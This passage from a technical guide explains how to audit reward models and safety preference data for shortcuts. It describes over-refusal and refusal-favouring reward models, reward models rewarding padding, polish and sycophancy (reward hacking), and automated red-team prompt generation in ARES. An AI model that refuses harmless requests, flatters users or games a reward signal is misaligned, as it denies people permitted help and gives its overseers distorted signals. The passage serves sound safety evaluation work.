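| Text and refusal | 74% |
| Text and length | 75% |
| Text and similarity to the prompt | 77% |
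| Text and toxicity | 78% |
| Text and all four | 83% |

Explicit features make part of the score easier to inspect, but the higher accuracy isn't evidence that the model is less biased. The test pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs, so the model may have become better at judging responses or at using shortcuts, and a balanced test would show which.

### Reading a random sample

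Automatic checks detect only the problems they were designed to measure. People had to read HH-RLHF to discover that only one in eight chosen responses to red-team prompts was acceptable.

Readers should see the two responses in random order, without the label, and mark each one acceptable or unacceptable before choosing between them. They should also note the biggest difference between the two, which may suggest new features to count.

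A small sample reveals only common faults. If 100 random pairs contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. A category that makes up 2% of the dataset will supply about two of those 100 pairs, so rare categories need their own samples.

### Changing one trait at a time

Developers can test whether a reward model responds to a trait by changing that trait in a response and scoring the response again. For example, they could put an apology in front of working instructions for a crime. The score shouldn't rise, but the refusal-only model would raise it by 2.2 points.

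Edits often change more than intended. As a control, the same editor can paraphrase the response without changing the trait. If the paraphrase also gains 0.5 points, the apology accounts for only about 1.7 points of the 2.2-point gain.

*RewardExplainer* automates the search for traits to test. A language model reads two responses that a reward model has scored and proposes reasons for the gap. Another model then makes two edits for each reason:

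- It adds the trait to the lower-scoring response, whose score should rise.
- It removes the trait from the higher-scoring response, whose score should fall.

The researchers first trained the explainer to imitate explanations from GPT-4o. They then trained it further with DPO, using explanations that passed both tests as the chosen responses. On 300 new pairs scored by one reward model, 48.4% of the best explainer's reasons passed both tests, compared with 35.6% of GPT-4o's.

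Even for the best explainer, therefore, more than half of the reasons failed at least one test. Yet its reasons correctly predicted which response the reward model preferred 91.6% of the time. An explanation can predict a preference well without naming its cause, so developers shouldn't skip the edits.

The method found six suspicious preferences from 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, a public reward model. These included preferences for padding, polished wording, repeating the user's details and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. To reduce such preferences, the researchers added a suspect trait to rejected responses and trained the reward models on the new pairs. They compared this with training on the same number of ordinary pairs. The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial tricks.

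| Reward model | Before | After ordinary pairs | After targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Ordinary pairs alone produced 60–71% of the improvement, so without that comparison the targeted edits would have looked far more effective. On JudgeBiasBench, another bias test, the targeted pairs accounted for most of the difference for the first two models. Accuracy on a general benchmark changed by less than 2 points.

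A safety team copying this method should add the trait to some chosen responses too. If apologies are added only to rejected responses, the reward model may learn to penalise apologies, including those in good refusals.

### Editing the reward model instead of the data

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, correct a trained reward model without retraining it. Many reward models turn a response into a long list of numbers, h, and compute the score as a weighted sum, w·h + b. The method changes only the weights w:

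1. It learns to detect seven traits in h, including length, confidence, formatting and sycophancy, from natural differences between responses and from controlled rewrites.
2. For each trait, it finds the direction C in which h changes along with the trait.
3. It removes part of w along that direction: w′ = w − λ·[(w·C)/(C·C)]·C. A validation set limits how large λ can be before too much accuracy is lost.
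4. For a new dataset, it picks the edits for the traits that most affect the scores there. This step doesn't need preference labels.

Across five reward models, combining several edits raised average accuracy on all three bias tests.

| Test | Original | Best retraining method | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.7% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
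| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

The 18-point gain on Arena-StyleConflict only brings the average to about the level of guessing. The effects on assistants trained with the reward model are better evidence. After reinforcement learning with the original RM-Mistral-7B, Qwen3-4B's average answer grew from 274 words to 331. With the edited version, it grew only to 285, and a separate judge rated the answers slightly better and less sycophantic.

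The seven traits don't include refusal wording, and the two-feature example shows why adding it could be risky. If harmlessness and refusal wording always occur together in the data, the trained weights are (2, 2), the direction for refusals is (1, 1), and an edit can't separate the two traits. The full edit subtracts 2 from both weights and leaves (0, 0), so the reward model can no longer recognise harm. The validation limit should block an edit this damaging, but then the bias stays.

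### Pairs from a different pipeline

If the test pairs are made the same way as the training pairs, they contain the same shortcuts, so developers should also test on pairs with different prompts, response models and labellers.

Accuracy can differ considerably between sources of safety pairs. *RM-OPD* (2026) reports the accuracy of six 7B judges and generative reward models on safety pairs from RMB, which has prompts from real conversations and labels from a model, and from PKU-SafeRLHF. All six were 7 to 13 points less accurate on PKU-SafeRLHF. RISE-Judge, for example, scored 80.4% on RMB and 67.1% on PKU-SafeRLHF.

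A drop like this can come from a shortcut, but the new pairs may also be closer in quality or have noisier labels. One way to check is to train a second reward model on pairs from the other pipeline and test it on held-out pairs from that pipeline. If it also does badly, the pairs are probably just difficult. If it does well where the original model didn't, the models have learned different things from the two datasets, and people should read the pairs on which they disagree.

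### What RewardBench 2 can and can't detect

Public benchmarks are a convenient source of outside pairs, but their design determines which biases they can expose. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) asks reward models to pick the best of four responses, so guessing scores 25%. For each of the 450 safety prompts, the correct response declines, at least in part, and the other three comply.

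The refusal-only model would therefore score close to 100%. A high score means that a reward model ranks refusals above compliance on these harmful prompts, but the test doesn't measure how it handles harmless ones. The safety pairs in the original *RewardBench* (2024) covered both harmful prompts and harmless ones that the assistant should not refuse.

In the 2025 results, Skywork's best reward models scored about 97% on safety. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, general models used as judges, scored 89.5% and 88.1%, though their providers' content filters may have blocked some requests. Small reward models can score much lower. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports safety scores for standard reward models of 21.6% when built on Qwen3-0.6B and 44.4% when built on Qwen3-1.7B.

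Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* database has results for 188 models and lists the benchmark as not saturated. That label covers the whole benchmark, but the leading safety scores leave little room for improvement.

RM-Bench tests whether polished styling can sway a reward model. It pairs a better response with a worse one that has more polished styling, according to *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026). These pairs and its two kinds of safety prompt make RM-Bench a useful complement to RewardBench 2.

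### Results by harm type and group

An average can also hide a failure on one kind of harm. A reward model that correctly ranks 95% of 900 test pairs about common harms and 45% of 100 pairs about a rare harm scores 90% overall. Each harm type needs its own score and enough test pairs to make that score reliable. With 40 pairs, random guessing has an expected score of 50% and a standard error of 8 points, so a score of 60% is only weak evidence that the model does better than guessing.

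To test for bias between groups, developers can change only the group mentioned in a harmless prompt and its two responses, a refusal and an answer. For each group, they subtract the answer's score from the refusal's. Suppose the difference is −1.0 when the prompt mentions young people and +0.5 when it mentions Muslims. The reward model's implied chance of preferring the refusal then rises from 27% to 62%, although the request is no more dangerous. Chehbouni and colleagues found similar gaps in trained assistants. By testing the reward model, developers can catch these gaps before reinforcement learning.

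### When the assistant and reward model fail together

When an assistant writes something harmful, reinforcement learning can correct it if the reward model scores the output low, but makes the problem worse if the score is high. In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues at Amazon looked for both cases.

A model with its refusals removed combines a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic into a red-team prompt. It also writes a safe response and a harmful one. The assistant answers the prompt, a judge checks the answer for harm, and the reward model scores the responses. Components that expose failures become more likely to appear in later prompts.

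| What fails | Assistant's answer | Reward model's scoring | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Safe | The prepared harmful response scores highly | Add a preference pair to the reward model's data |
| Assistant | Harmful | The answer scores low | Use the prompt in reinforcement learning |
| Both | Harmful | The answer scores highly | Do both |

The researchers repaired the reward model before using it to train the assistant. They also added general helpfulness data and examples meant to reduce over-refusal. They tested the method on Qwen3-1.7B, with a 4B reward model from Skywork.

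| Safety data | Safe answers on HarmBench | Safe answers on StrongREJECT | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 79% | 7% |
| About 10,800 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs | 88% | 94% | 9% |
| 4,000 ARES samples | 95% | 97% | 10% |

Without the data against over-refusal, the last figure rose to 19%.

Repairing the reward model as well as the assistant seems to improve safety. When the researchers trained the assistant on 3,000 ARES prompts without repairing the reward model, 86% of its HarmBench answers were safe. When they repaired both, 2,000 samples were enough to reach 91%. The repaired reward model also did better on pairs from outside ARES. According to the appendix of *ARES* (2026), its accuracy on RewardBench's DoNotAnswer prompts rose from 78.7% to 94.8%, while its chat and reasoning scores changed by less than half a point.

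The search found a failure in 63.5% of attempts before the repair and 4.3% afterwards. The second figure probably overstates overall safety because it comes from running the same kind of search again, and a different attacker might find many more failures. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on its judge and its list of attack components, and covers only single text prompts.

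### How well benchmark scores predict behaviour

A reward model's accuracy matters mainly because of what it does to an assistant. Malik and colleagues tested this link in two ways.

The first was *best-of-N sampling*, in which a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, with 16 answers per prompt, the average RewardBench 2 score correlated strongly (r = 0.87) with performance on other tasks, which covered mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and following instructions, but not safety.

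The second was reinforcement learning, where the link was much weaker. The researchers used 17 reward models to train Tülu 3 8B, starting from a version that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table shows four of the results.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 average | Average after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu, trained on reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
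| Built on Tülu, weak | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on Tülu, strong | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

A very low benchmark score predicted a bad assistant, but above about 50, higher scores brought almost no gain. The reward model with the highest score barely improved the assistant. The two came from different branches of the Llama family. Reward models trained on prompts unlike those used in reinforcement learning also did worse than expected from their scores.

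*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training.

A benchmark can help developers reject poor reward models but not choose among good ones. For a safety dataset, they still need to train an assistant, even a small one, and measure its harmful answers and over-refusals. Best-of-N sampling takes less compute and can be done first. If the answers the reward model selects contain many more apologies than the average candidate, reinforcement learning will probably push the assistant the same way.

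### Biases that come from the base model

Some biases don't come from the pairs at all. A reward model keeps some of what its underlying language model learned in pretraining.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom".

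To find the cause, the researchers trained reward models on both base models with identical preference pairs and settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. Roughly 100,000 pairs or more mostly removed it, but a gap between Qwen and the other two remained.

These tests measured values in one-word answers, so they don't show that attitudes to refusal persist in the same way. Results in RewardBench 2 hint that they might. When Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the same combined data, the best one built on Tülu 3's supervised version scored 89.8% on safety, compared with 79.8% for the best one built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. They also found that reward models rank responses from their own base model's family somewhat higher than other reward models do.

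To tell whether a bias comes from the preference pairs or the base model, developers can train two reward models on the same pairs, starting from different base models. If both show the bias, it probably comes from the pairs. If only one does, it probably comes from that model's base. Developers can also reverse all the labels and retrain, which should reverse a bias learned from the pairs but leave an inherited one mostly unchanged.

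### Choosing a repair

The right repair depends on whether the dataset already contains the evidence that the reward model needs.

| Fault | Repair |
|---|---|
| A trait predicts the label, but there are many good counterexamples | Rebalance, by giving the counterexamples more weight or dropping some of the other pairs |
| A trait predicts the label and counterexamples are rare | Collect pairs in which the trait loses |
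| Length, stock phrases or formatting give the label away | Rewrite responses on both sides |
| One model wrote most of the chosen responses | Collect again, pairing responses from the same model |
| A label is wrong | Reverse it if reviewers agree, and otherwise drop the pair |
| Both responses are unacceptable | Rewrite one into a good response, or drop the pair |
| A harm type or group has too few prompts | Collect more |
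| The bias comes from the base model | Change the base model, or collect pairs that directly oppose the bias |

In the worked audit, rebalancing alone would be a poor choice. The refusal won 630 of the 700 pairs and lost 70, so dropping pairs until the counts matched would leave only 140. Giving the 70 losses nine times the weight would keep all the data, but any errors among them would also count nine times. In ten of the 70, the refusal lost on a harmful prompt, so some errors are likely.

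Suppose instead that reviewers find that all 40 labels are wrong on the harmless prompts where the refusal won. Reversing them leaves 590 pairs in which the refusal won and 110 in which it lost. Adding 480 pairs with harmless prompts and useful chosen answers would make the two counts equal. The new prompts should cover the same topics as the harmful ones.

Each repair can create a new shortcut. If one model writes all 480 useful answers, its style will predict the label on harmless prompts. The developers should rerun the checks after the repair, using test pairs that were not used to find the original fault.
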